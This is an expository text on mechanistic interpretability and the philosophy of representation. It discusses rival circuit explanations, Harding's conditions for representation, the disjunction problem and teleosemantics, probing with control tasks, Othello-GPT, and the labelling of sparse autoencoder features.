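If two explanations of a network describe different steps, it is natural to think that at least one is wrong, and that we don't understand the network until we know which. Méloux and colleagues trace this expectation partly to psychology, since people prefer a single coherent story and find several unsatisfying.

Pluralists in the philosophy of science reply that the world is too complicated for one explanation to cover everything. Explanations can coexist if they serve different purposes or describe different levels, as the clock and the abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues might. But this doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who compared explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying the network.

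A bolder reply is that an explanation only has to let us predict and control the network's behaviour. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used this argument in the dispute over interpretability illusions, defending distributed alignment search partly because its results still support prediction and control. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

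The comparison is only partly apt. The two versions of mechanics predict the same results for every experiment, whereas two explanations of a network usually do so only for the experiments that researchers have run. The two XOR formulas that differ by swapping 0 and 1 are like the physics case, and we can use either. With rival circuits, the difference can matter in practice. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a model from doing something and disables the one circuit that a search has found. If the model can do the same thing another way, the behaviour may continue. So someone who cares only about control still needs to know whether there are alternatives, even if they don't believe that one explanation must be the true one.

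Researchers who want a unique explanation could set stricter standards, such as choosing the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation either to account for the whole network, with a causal reason for leaving any part out, or to pass several independent kinds of test. They also accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

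Chen and colleagues accept that the circuits they found are meaningful and have causal effects, but argue that nobody should call one of them *the* mechanism for a task. A successful search supports the claim that a circuit can produce the behaviour, but researchers need to search separately for alternatives before claiming that the network has no other way to produce it.

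## What makes an internal state represent a concept

Researchers may agree that a matching network uses the three-step algorithm, and agree on which hidden units carry the variable "the second pair match". They may still disagree about whether those units *represent* the sameness of the second pair, which was the strongest of the four claims about the network. Some concepts of representation are so broad that almost any state qualifies. More demanding ones require that the system use the state, or that the state could be wrong. Even if a state clearly represents something, we need a reason to say that it represents one thing and not another.

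### Carrying information, being usable and being used

In *Use and usability*, Ben Baker, Richard Lange, Andrew Richmond and colleagues sort concepts of representation into three levels, which are unrelated to Marr's:

- At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about.
- At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, or be in a format that the system could use.
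- At Level 3, the system must actually use the state.

The hand-built matching network shows how a state can meet some of these requirements but not others. Its hidden units h₃ and h₄ compare the third and fourth inputs, x₃ and x₄, each of which is 0 or 1. Suppose we copy these two units but give the copies no outgoing connections.

| Part of the network | Carries information about whether the second pair match | A weighted sum recovers the information | Changing this part can change the answer |
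|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and x₄ | Yes | No | Yes |
| h₃ and h₄ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The unconnected copy | Yes | Yes | No |

The usual measure of the information that a state h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z to begin with, and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know h. If all four combinations of x₃ and x₄ are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether they match. The two hidden units together remove all of it. By itself, h₃ removes only about 0.31 bits, because it is 1 for just one of the two kinds of mismatch, and x₃ by itself removes none.

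Level 1 is attractive mainly because researchers can measure information and compare encodings without first settling a philosophical dispute. But information is everywhere. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. Level 1 also doesn't account for mistakes. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image may reach to the left for an object on the right, and we naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though it carries as much information about the object's location as before.

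Level 2 can explain what the layers of a network accomplish. Processing a picture never adds information about it, so at Level 1 the later layers can be no better than the input, but they can make the information easier to use. The retina's signals contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before it can easily identify the object. Similarly, h₃ and h₄ contain no more information than x₃ and x₄, but they let a single weighted sum recover the comparison. The weakness of Level 2 is that researchers have to assume which tasks matter and which formats the system can read, since even an encrypted file is usable for anyone who has the key.

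Usable information may also go unused, as in the unconnected copy. Evidence for Level 3 usually comes from interventions. For example, when a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, many of its neurones carry information about motion, but researchers can change its judgement by stimulating a particular region. This supports a claim about how the monkey actually makes the judgement, whereas evidence for Level 2 supports only a claim about how it might. Level 3 can also exclude information that is stored but not yet used. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound may not act on it until they learn the language, although the memory may help them learn.

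The first row of the table shows that even causal evidence doesn't settle what a state represents. Changing x₃ and x₄ can change the network's answer, but we would normally say that they represent the two objects, and that h₃ and h₄ represent whether the objects match. *Use and usability* gives the example of a part of the frog's brain that responds to small moving dark spots and makes the frog snap at them. Researchers have known this for decades, but they still disagree about whether the activity there means "frog food" or "small moving object".

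### Harding's three conditions

Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on philosophical work about the mind to propose three conditions. A pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if:

1. the pattern carries information about the property;
2. the system uses that information to perform the task;
3. the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

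Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. Geiger and colleagues, who include Harding, apply them to the variable B₂, "the second pair match", which corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the hand-built network.

As shown above, h₃ and h₄ meet the information condition. To test for use, Harding proposes removing the information while leaving everything else unchanged, then checking that the system gets worse in the expected way. For example, if we erase the information that "man" is singular, a language model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities as continuations of "the man with the children". A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that we had found the model's representation of number. We can run a crude version of this test on the matching network by holding h₃ and h₄ at zero, so that they no longer vary with the input.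 The network then gets 8 of the 16 possible inputs right instead of all 16, and the errors are exactly the inputs in which the two members of the second pair differ.

The units can also misrepresent the input. On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), both pairs match, so the correct output is True. If we set h₃ to 1 by hand, the units are in the state that normally occurs with a mismatch, and the network outputs False.

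We can run this test in reverse to find out whether a real error comes from misrepresentation. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, changing the relevant state to the one for a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts something close to the first two conditions but drops the third. In Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Harding includes the misrepresentation condition because it helps explain failures, but Yetman objects that errors and failures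 don't always go together. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while another driver whose map shows only the highways correctly does very well by keeping to them.

These cases show that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success, but they don't show that a representation could be incapable of error. The second map is wrong about every side street, so it meets Harding's condition. A better reason for the condition than the one Yetman attacks is that we can't say what a state represents without some account of error.

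### The disjunction problem

Suppose a state in an animal's brain becomes active whenever the animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the animal mistook the horse for one. But the state might instead mean "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case the animal made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses it to question strong claims about what AI models represent.

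Using information to decide what a state represents makes it harder to explain how the state could misrepresent. If a state is active for all dogs, all dimly lit horses and nothing else, it is a perfect indicator of "dog, or horse in poor light" but an imperfect indicator of "dog". A researcher who chose the content with the highest mutual information would therefore always choose the one that counts errors as correct. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense of information, a state can't carry the information that there is a dog unless there is one. As Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), if representation were just carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

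Besides dogs or horses, the state might represent something between the dog and the brain, such as the pattern of reflected light or the image on the retina, because it varies with these too. In an image classifier, a state that responds to photographs of dogs might represent dogs, dog-shaped patches of an image, or the kinds of background that dogs usually appear against.

### Content from selection and training

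One popular answer, called *teleosemantics*, is that a state's content depends on its teleological function, and therefore on its history. For example, a frog snaps at little black flying things because enough of them have been flies, and flies are nutritious. If it swallows a lead pellet, the response has failed to perform its function. On this view, the dog state means "dog" if it persisted because responding to dogs was useful. It doesn't also mean "dimly lit horse", because responding to those horses didn't help it persist.

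Teleosemantic theories differ over which part of the system matters most. Ruth Millikan emphasises the *consumer*, the part that uses the state, and Karen Neander emphasises the *producer*, the part that generates it. This difference affects what counts as misrepresentation. Harding notes that supporters of Neander's approach usually deny that a state misrepresents if the producer is working properly and the only problem is in the environment, such as poor light.

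In a neural network, training is the natural substitute for evolution. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes training as adjusting a single network in response to individual examples, which makes it more like an animal learning from feedback than like natural selection, which chooses among many individuals. Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics counts both natural selection and learning as "stabilising processes". In his summary, a state represents by standing in a relation to the world that the system exploits to perform some function.

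What training stabilises depends on what it rewards. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is wrong if the model's task is to state the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people are likely to write. The first stage of training supports the second description, because the model learns to predict the next word of existing texts and nothing discourages a false continuation if it is the most probable one. Many models are then trained further on human ratings of their answers, and raters can prefer an answer because it is true. On this kind of theory, the later training could therefore give a state a content that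 it did not have before.

A state's history is a complicated guide to what it represents. Harding points out that the stages of training have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt should count as another stabilising process. A state might form in one stage and acquire a new use in the next, so a theory that bases content on history would need a rule for which stage fixes the state's content.

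An old objection to classical teleosemantics uses Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so classical teleosemantics implies that nothing in its brain represents anything. Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts this about the first moment, but holds that Swampman's states can gain content once it begins to learn from its surroundings. The hand-built matching network also has no training history, because somebody chose its weights. If h₃ and h₄ represent sameness, the designer's purpose has to give them that content, as training does in other networks.

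A state's history is also not enough to give it content unless the system uses the state. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains which content a state has within a system already organised to use such states, but not how such a system comes about. In a network, training can give a state a content-fixing function only if later layers use the state.

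### Content from downstream use

Perhaps we can ignore history and look only at what the system does with a state now. Geiger and colleagues take the meanings of a system's inputs and outputs as given, and suggest that the states in between get their meanings from their causal roles. If x₃ and x₄ stand for two faces and the output stands for True or False, then h₃ and h₄ represent whether the faces have the same expression, because that is the role B₂ plays in the algorithm. This approach has an advantage for neural networks, since researchers can measure causal roles directly, while the relevant history may involve trillions of words of training text.

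However, appealing to a state's immediate effects doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If a dog and a dimly lit horse produce exactly the same state, later parts of the system receive the same signal and respond in the same way, so their response gives no basis for counting one case as a mistake and not the other.

*Conceptual role* theories are more helpful because they make a state's content depend on how it interacts with many other states. In a language model, a state for "dog" might make words such as "barks" and "puppy" more likely. These effects suit dogs and not horses, whatever the lighting. Harding reports that several researchers consider this a natural way to explain meaning in language models, but that it may not explain how a model's states refer to things outside the text. Ellie Pavlick, for example, adds a separate causal theory of reference. Saying that "barks" *suits*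 dogs also assumes some standard for what the system ought to conclude.

### Content from structural resemblance

A map represents a city partly because the relations between points on the map match the relations between places in the city. According to structural theories of content, some internal states represent things in the same way. The best-known example is the rat's place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so their connections preserve the layout of the area, and some models of route planning use this.

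This gives another way to understand mistakes. A map can show a café on the wrong street because the map's other points determine which street is which. Similarly, a state that lies between the states for wolves and foxes may be the "dog" state even when a horse caused it.

Researchers have found many such resemblances in language models. Iwan Williams discusses a study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who compared the activations that colour words produce with a standard three-dimensional arrangement of colours. Words for similar colours tended to have similar activations, though the match was modest. Williams warns that finding a resemblance is not enough, since structures resemble each other far too easily. The distances between states in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between some asteroids in a distant galaxy. For a resemblance to give a state content, the system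 must exploit it, which involves two requirements:

- Later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the internal states. If neurones happen to differ slightly in colour, those differences can't represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to them.
- The system's success at its tasks must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented. The asteroids fail this test.

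There is some evidence that language models meet the first requirement. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how models name capital cities, and found that the models add a particular vector to the country's vector in certain layers. Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

The second requirement, that the resemblance helps explain the model's success, is harder to establish. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so states that match the statistics of colour words will also match the colours themselves. The resemblance to colours might then be only a side effect. Williams concludes that language models trained only on text might still represent the outside world, but that this depends on their tasks. Williams uses their training history to determine those tasks,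 so structural theories need much the same historical facts as teleosemantics.

Landau and Keren apply a similar criticism to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the proposal that large AI models come to have similar internal structures because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence is that models arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar ways as they get bigger. This shows that the models resemble each other, but it doesn't show what their states are about. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that accidental correlations become more common as models grow. When they corrected for this, much of the reported similarity disappeared, though some remained at a more local level.

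### When an algorithm includes the network's mistakes

The disjunction problem is especially difficult if we use causal abstraction to determine what a network's states represent. Suppose a network trained on the three-shape version of the matching task makes only one mistake, which is to treat a square followed by a pentagon as a match when they are the second pair. We would like to say that its state for the second comparison misrepresents this pair as the same.

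We can write a second algorithm, M′, that is identical to the usual three-step algorithm, M, except that its variable for the second pair is true if the shapes match or are a square followed by a pentagon.

| | M | M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Network's answers predicted correctly | 72 of 81 | 81 of 81 |
| IIA for the second comparison, over all swaps | 89% | 100% |
| The network's state for a square and a pentagon | Wrong | Right |

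Under the definition of implementation that Geiger and colleagues defend, the network strictly speaking implements M′, not M. But M′ contains no misrepresentation. The network still gives wrong answers, but only because it faithfully follows a bad algorithm. We could write any other mistake into the algorithm in the same way. So a network can misrepresent something only if we are entitled to prefer an algorithm that fits the network less well. Geiger and colleagues accept this and suggest several reasons that might justify the preference.

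#### Simplicity and generalisation

M is simpler than M′, and we often prefer simple explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, because a good explanation uses regularities in the data to describe it more briefly. They add that some compressions, such as zip files, do not help us understand the data.

Compression favours M′ over M, though. To recover the network's actual answers from M, we would also have to specify which 9 of the 81 are wrong, which takes about 38 bits for an arbitrary 9. With M′, we only have to specify one of the six possible mismatched pairs, which takes less than 3 bits. The mistake is a regularity, so the shortest complete description of the network includes it. M is the better choice only if we decide that the mistakes aren't part of what we want to explain, and whether they are is the point in dispute.

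Geiger and colleagues also value the ability to predict new cases. This is a strong reason to prefer M to a lookup table, but not to M′. M′ makes the same predictions as M about hexagons and arrows, because its exception involves only squares and pentagons.

#### Correction and history

A better reason is that training may be pushing the network towards M. Geiger and colleagues cite Cameron Buckner's *forward-looking* theory of content, on which a system's tendency to correct its errors helps to determine what its states represent. If training continues, each square followed by a pentagon will produce a wrong answer and a change in the weights. We can then use M, but not M′, to predict which way the network is likely to change.

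This reason has two limits. Most networks stop learning when training ends, so there may be nothing to correct them afterward. Training also scores only the final answer, so it could fix the mistake by making a later layer compensate, leaving the state for the second comparison unchanged.

Teleosemantics offers a reason to prefer M's description of the state to M′'s, and this reason still applies after training ends. The state exists because it helped the network get right answers by tracking whether the second pair matched. Treating a square and a pentagon as a match only lowered the network's score. Explaining why training produced the state therefore requires M's description, but not the exception in M′.

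Training history alone can't decide between the two descriptions if the training examples never included a square followed by a pentagon. The state would then have fitted both descriptions on every example, so both would explain its success equally well. Simplicity can then break the tie, because M has no errors to account for among the examples that shaped the network. The best case for preferring M therefore appeals to both history and simplicity. M is the simplest algorithm that explains why training rewarded the state.

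This answer has the strange consequence that two networks with the same weights can differ in whether they misrepresent something. Suppose a second network has the same weights as the first, but its training labels consistently treated a square followed by a pentagon as a match. The first network misrepresents the pair, but the second doesn't, because its state does what training rewarded. No experiment on the networks themselves could distinguish them. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can define error relative to a task that the researcher chooses, as Harding does. That is enough for most practical purposes, but a different choice of task can then change what counts as a mistake, which brings Harding's account closer to Egan's view of content as a gloss.

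### Representing sameness and having the concept of sameness

Even if h₃ and h₄ represent the sameness of the second pair, the network may not have the *concept* of sameness. Philosophers usually think that having a concept requires more than having a state that represents the right property.

The best-known further condition is Gareth Evans's *generality constraint*. Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is hungry should also be able to think that Anna is hungry. A thinker with the concept of sameness should be able to apply it to any two things they can think about. The hand-built network can't do this. It has one detector for whether the first and second objects are the same and a separate one for the third and fourth, but it can't compare the second with the third, although it receives both.

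Other philosophers tie concepts to reasoning. For them, someone who understands sameness of shape should be able to infer that if one object matches a second, and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third. Davidson also held that thinkers must understand that their own judgements can be mistaken. Harding's third condition requires only that a state can be wrong, not that the system understands that it can be.

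Fodor rejected these additions. He held that to have a concept is to have a mental symbol that stands in the right relation to a property, whatever inferences the thinker makes with it. His view requires less of a system that represents sameness before it counts as having the concept, but depends more on solving the disjunction problem.

Tests with new objects are relevant to both claims. If a child can match shapes and faces but not arrows, even though she can tell the arrows apart, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that her internal state represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain. Yetman thinks that a general account of representation shouldn't be tied to one task, since having a map of Toronto should explain how someone gets from any part of the city to any other. This requirement is more reasonable for concepts than for representation in general, where it may be too strict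 because a detector that works only for faces can still be right or wrong about them.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports activations in a language model that distinguish coherent from incoherent language and predict how the model will classify a text, but it likewise does not conclude that the model has represented impossibility. It argues that the structure should be called a concept only if it also generalises to new systems of rules, holds up across different subjects and models, and helps cause the model's judgements. The requirement about other models seems out of place, since one model could have a concept that others lack. The remaining requirements are sensible, but a detector could meet them without meeting Evans's condition or Davidson's.

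*Use and usability* makes a related point about minds in general. A system could have representations at all three levels without having beliefs or understanding anything. When we say that a person can represent what "unicorn" means, we may only be describing the ability we want to explain. An internal state that is active for unicorns could be part of the explanation, but we would still have to find out how the person uses it to recognise a picture of a unicorn, follow a story about one, and know that unicorns don't exist.

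## What probes, feature labels and steering show about concepts

Suppose we want to know whether a language model has a state that represents nouns. We could train a small model to pick out nouns from the language model's activations (probing), look for a feature that is active on nouns (feature labelling), or change the activations and see whether the language model starts to treat a verb as a noun (steering). Any one of these methods can succeed when the others would fail, so success with one supports a narrower claim than "the model represents nouns".

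### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations h at one layer, and labels each input with the property of interest. The network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and training adjusts A and b until the right label usually gets the highest probability. A probe with a hidden layer computes softmax(W₂ReLU(W₁h)). The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs. According to Barez and colleagues, probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information in activations, such as grammatical categories and sentence length.

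High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the network has computed the property, because a powerful probe can compute it itself. Suppose we train probes on the raw inputs x₃ and x₄ of the matching network. A linear probe can't determine whether they match. A probe with two hidden units can do so every time, because training can give those units the same weights as h₃ and h₄, so that the probe makes the comparison itself.

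In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this problem. Their real task was to label each word in English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

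| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech equally well. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo sorts words by part of speech. On a second task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, one probe did slightly better with random rules than with the real ones.

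Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's second layer were less accurate than probes on the first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

In a control task, a word such as *love* always has the same randomly assigned label, although in natural language it can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this reduces the task to trivial memorisation, unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its own probing method scored 74.48 per cent on such a task, which would have made it look like the least selective method tested, although another experiment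 in the paper pointed the opposite way. A probe can give *love* its random label only if the activations carry the word's identity, so control accuracy depends partly on the network. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect a probe, but it does not prove that the probe alone produced the result.

Researchers now also design controls to rule out specific alternative explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect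 probe scores 1, the average margin was about 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

Even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show that the network *uses* the information. A linear probe would succeed on the unconnected copy of h₃ and h₄, even though that copy can't affect the answer.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of concept

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as A4, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per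 cent of the time. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27 per cent for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at Othello-GPT's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25 per cent of the time on the random network, so the probe could not work out the board just from the information about the moves that a random network preserves. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board non-linearly.

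In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
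| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Algebra explains the difference. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then m = c × t is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and c = m × t. If the activations encode m and t linearly, a probe for colour has to multiply them, which a weighted sum cannot do, just as it cannot compute XNOR. The 75 per cent also makes sense, because about half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the other colours would score about that.

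The two teams' probing results are compatible, because whether Othello-GPT encodes "the board" linearly depends on how we describe the board. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They give the example of a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second description may be more natural in a network that calculates gravity.

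#### Whether the model uses the board

Both teams also tested whether the model uses this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, with 0.10 errors instead of 2.72.

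These experiments are strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board, but they don't favour "mine" over "black", because when it is black's turn, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing it from white to black. The evidence for "mine" comes from the simpler encoding and from how the model processes moves. Some parts of its attention mechanism attend only to every other move, which separates the current player's moves from the opponent's. The rules of Othello also treat both colours alike, so predicting legal moves only requires distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's.

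Probes can recover information that a model doesn't appear to use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained a one-layer version of Othello-GPT that played legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes recovered the board from that layer about as well as from the first layer of larger models. But interventions, unlike the probes, indicated that a four-layer model used the encoded board to choose its moves and the one-layer model didn't.

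Even in the full model, the board state only partly explains how moves are chosen. In late-game positions, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the model's internal board state still changed its late moves, so it may use both methods. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence that a range of models trained on Othello moves, including Llama 2 and Mistral, learn the board.

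### How sparse autoencoders find features

Probes require researchers to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without being given any concepts. It takes a network's activations x and computes

- a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), a long list of feature activations;
- x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec, an attempt to reconstruct x from that list.

Training reduces the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

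The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, so it is lower when only a few features are active, and λ sets its weight. Another common design, the Top-K SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the k highest activations. An SAE usually has many more features than the original layer has units, because single units often respond to several unrelated things and researchers hope a larger set of features will separate them.

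A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a network's activations using few active features. Its training loss doesn't measure whether those features match concepts or affect the network's later layers. A feature can therefore help with reconstruction without matching anything a person would name or being used by the network.

A researcher, or another language model, labels a feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that in practice a feature's interpretation comes from a set of examples, although the feature is a direction.

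### One feature and several labels

A feature fires on a token (a word or word fragment) when its activation is above zero. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens in a large text, and 900 of them are about bridges. The label "bridges" then has a *precision* of 900/1,000 = 0.9. But the text contains 9,000 tokens about bridges, so the label's *recall*, the share of bridge tokens on which the feature fires, is only 900/9,000 = 0.1. Someone who looked only at the tokens where the feature fires would call it a bridge feature, although it does not fire on 8,100 of the 9,000 bridge tokens.

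Other labels may fit better. Suppose 850 of the 900 bridge tokens are about suspension bridges, the 100 non-bridge tokens are about aerial cable cars, and all 1,000 are about tourist sights.

| Label | Tokens it applies to | Tokens among these where the feature fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 9,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tourist sights | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
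| Suspension bridges | 1,000 | 850 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Things that hang from cables | 1,120 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

"Things that hang from cables" fits best overall, though few people would think of it first. The feature might also represent bridges in general but fire only when the evidence is very strong. Or it might cover whichever bridges the SAE's other features leave out, and then no short phrase would describe it. If a researcher looked only at the twenty strongest examples, and all of them were about famous suspension bridges, all of these interpretations would seem to fit.

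Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into one number, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). F1 is 0.18 for "bridges" and about 0.90 for "things that hang from cables". A high F1 is good evidence about when a feature fires, but it doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because "suspension bridge or cable car" would score just as well as "things that hang from cables" if the two labels apply to the same tokens.

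### Testing features against human concepts

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a feature can match a concept. A feature *detects* a concept if it fires on every example of it. It *separates* the concept if it also doesn't fire on anything else in the data. It *approximates* the concept if it matches the concept's region to within a small error across the whole activation space, including states that no example produces. Detection is a weak requirement, since a feature that always fires detects every concept, but the invented bridge feature doesn't meet it for bridges.

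The same definitions apply to a group of features that must all fire together, and some concepts need such a group. In an SAE with ReLU, a feature fires on every state on one side of a flat boundary. If other concepts surround a concept, no single boundary can separate it from them. In one artificial example of this kind, a single feature reached an F1 of 0.405, and seven features together reached 0.887. Some of the seven were not selective by themselves, so a feature that is hard to label may still be a useful part of a description.

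Zhang and colleagues also studied 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with tokens grouped by first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70 per cent of its tokens. This feature closely matched the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The feature for *b* also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and such features were often biased towards tokens with the letter in second place. "*b* near the start" would be a more accurate label than "starts with *b*". But a rule for *b* that scored 0.93 on held-out tokens had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a test on a limited sample can make a label look much more accurate than it is.

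#### Hierarchies

Many human concepts form hierarchies. Every token that starts with *st* also starts with *s*, so the feature for *st* should fire only where the feature for *s* does. Zhang and colleagues checked 58,104 such pairs and found this strict order in only 0.8 per cent. In 39 per cent, both concepts had the same feature.

They had more success when they started from features rather than human concepts. They looked for pairs in which one feature fired on at least 70 per cent of the tokens that activated the other. When the broader feature was fairly specific, 70 per cent of the pairs were a genuine category and subcategory, such as news media and Reuters. However, 87 per cent of the narrower features belonged under a very broad feature instead.

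Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, examined six kinds of SAE trained on image models. They required, among other things, that a general feature such as "tennis" be active whenever a specific one such as "tennis racket" is, and usually at least as strongly. Most of the SAEs produced hierarchies with only two levels. One kind had a hierarchy built into its design, but its lower-level features were no more specific than its higher-level ones.

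A common problem was *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general one should cover. The training loss helps explain this. If a "tennis racket" feature already includes what is needed to reconstruct "tennis", also activating a separate "tennis" feature increases the loss and barely improves the reconstruction. The "tennis" feature may then fail to activate on images of tennis rackets, even though they are some of the most obvious examples of tennis. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which both features are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens.

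The features still formed some sensible groups. One SAE divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. It also grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under a single "pool" feature, probably because the image model, CLIP, had learned from captions as well as pictures. The label "water" would fit many of this feature's examples but miss their connection to billiards.

#### Changing one thing in a picture

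In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs that people had already labelled with properties such as the pattern on a bird's breast. They matched each property with up to three features and measured the F1 score of each match. They then made pairs of pictures that differed in just one property, for example by changing a bird's plain breast to a spotted one. After that change, the features for "spotted" should turn on and those for "plain" should turn off. If only the breast has changed, a response can't be due to a background that spotted birds happen to share.

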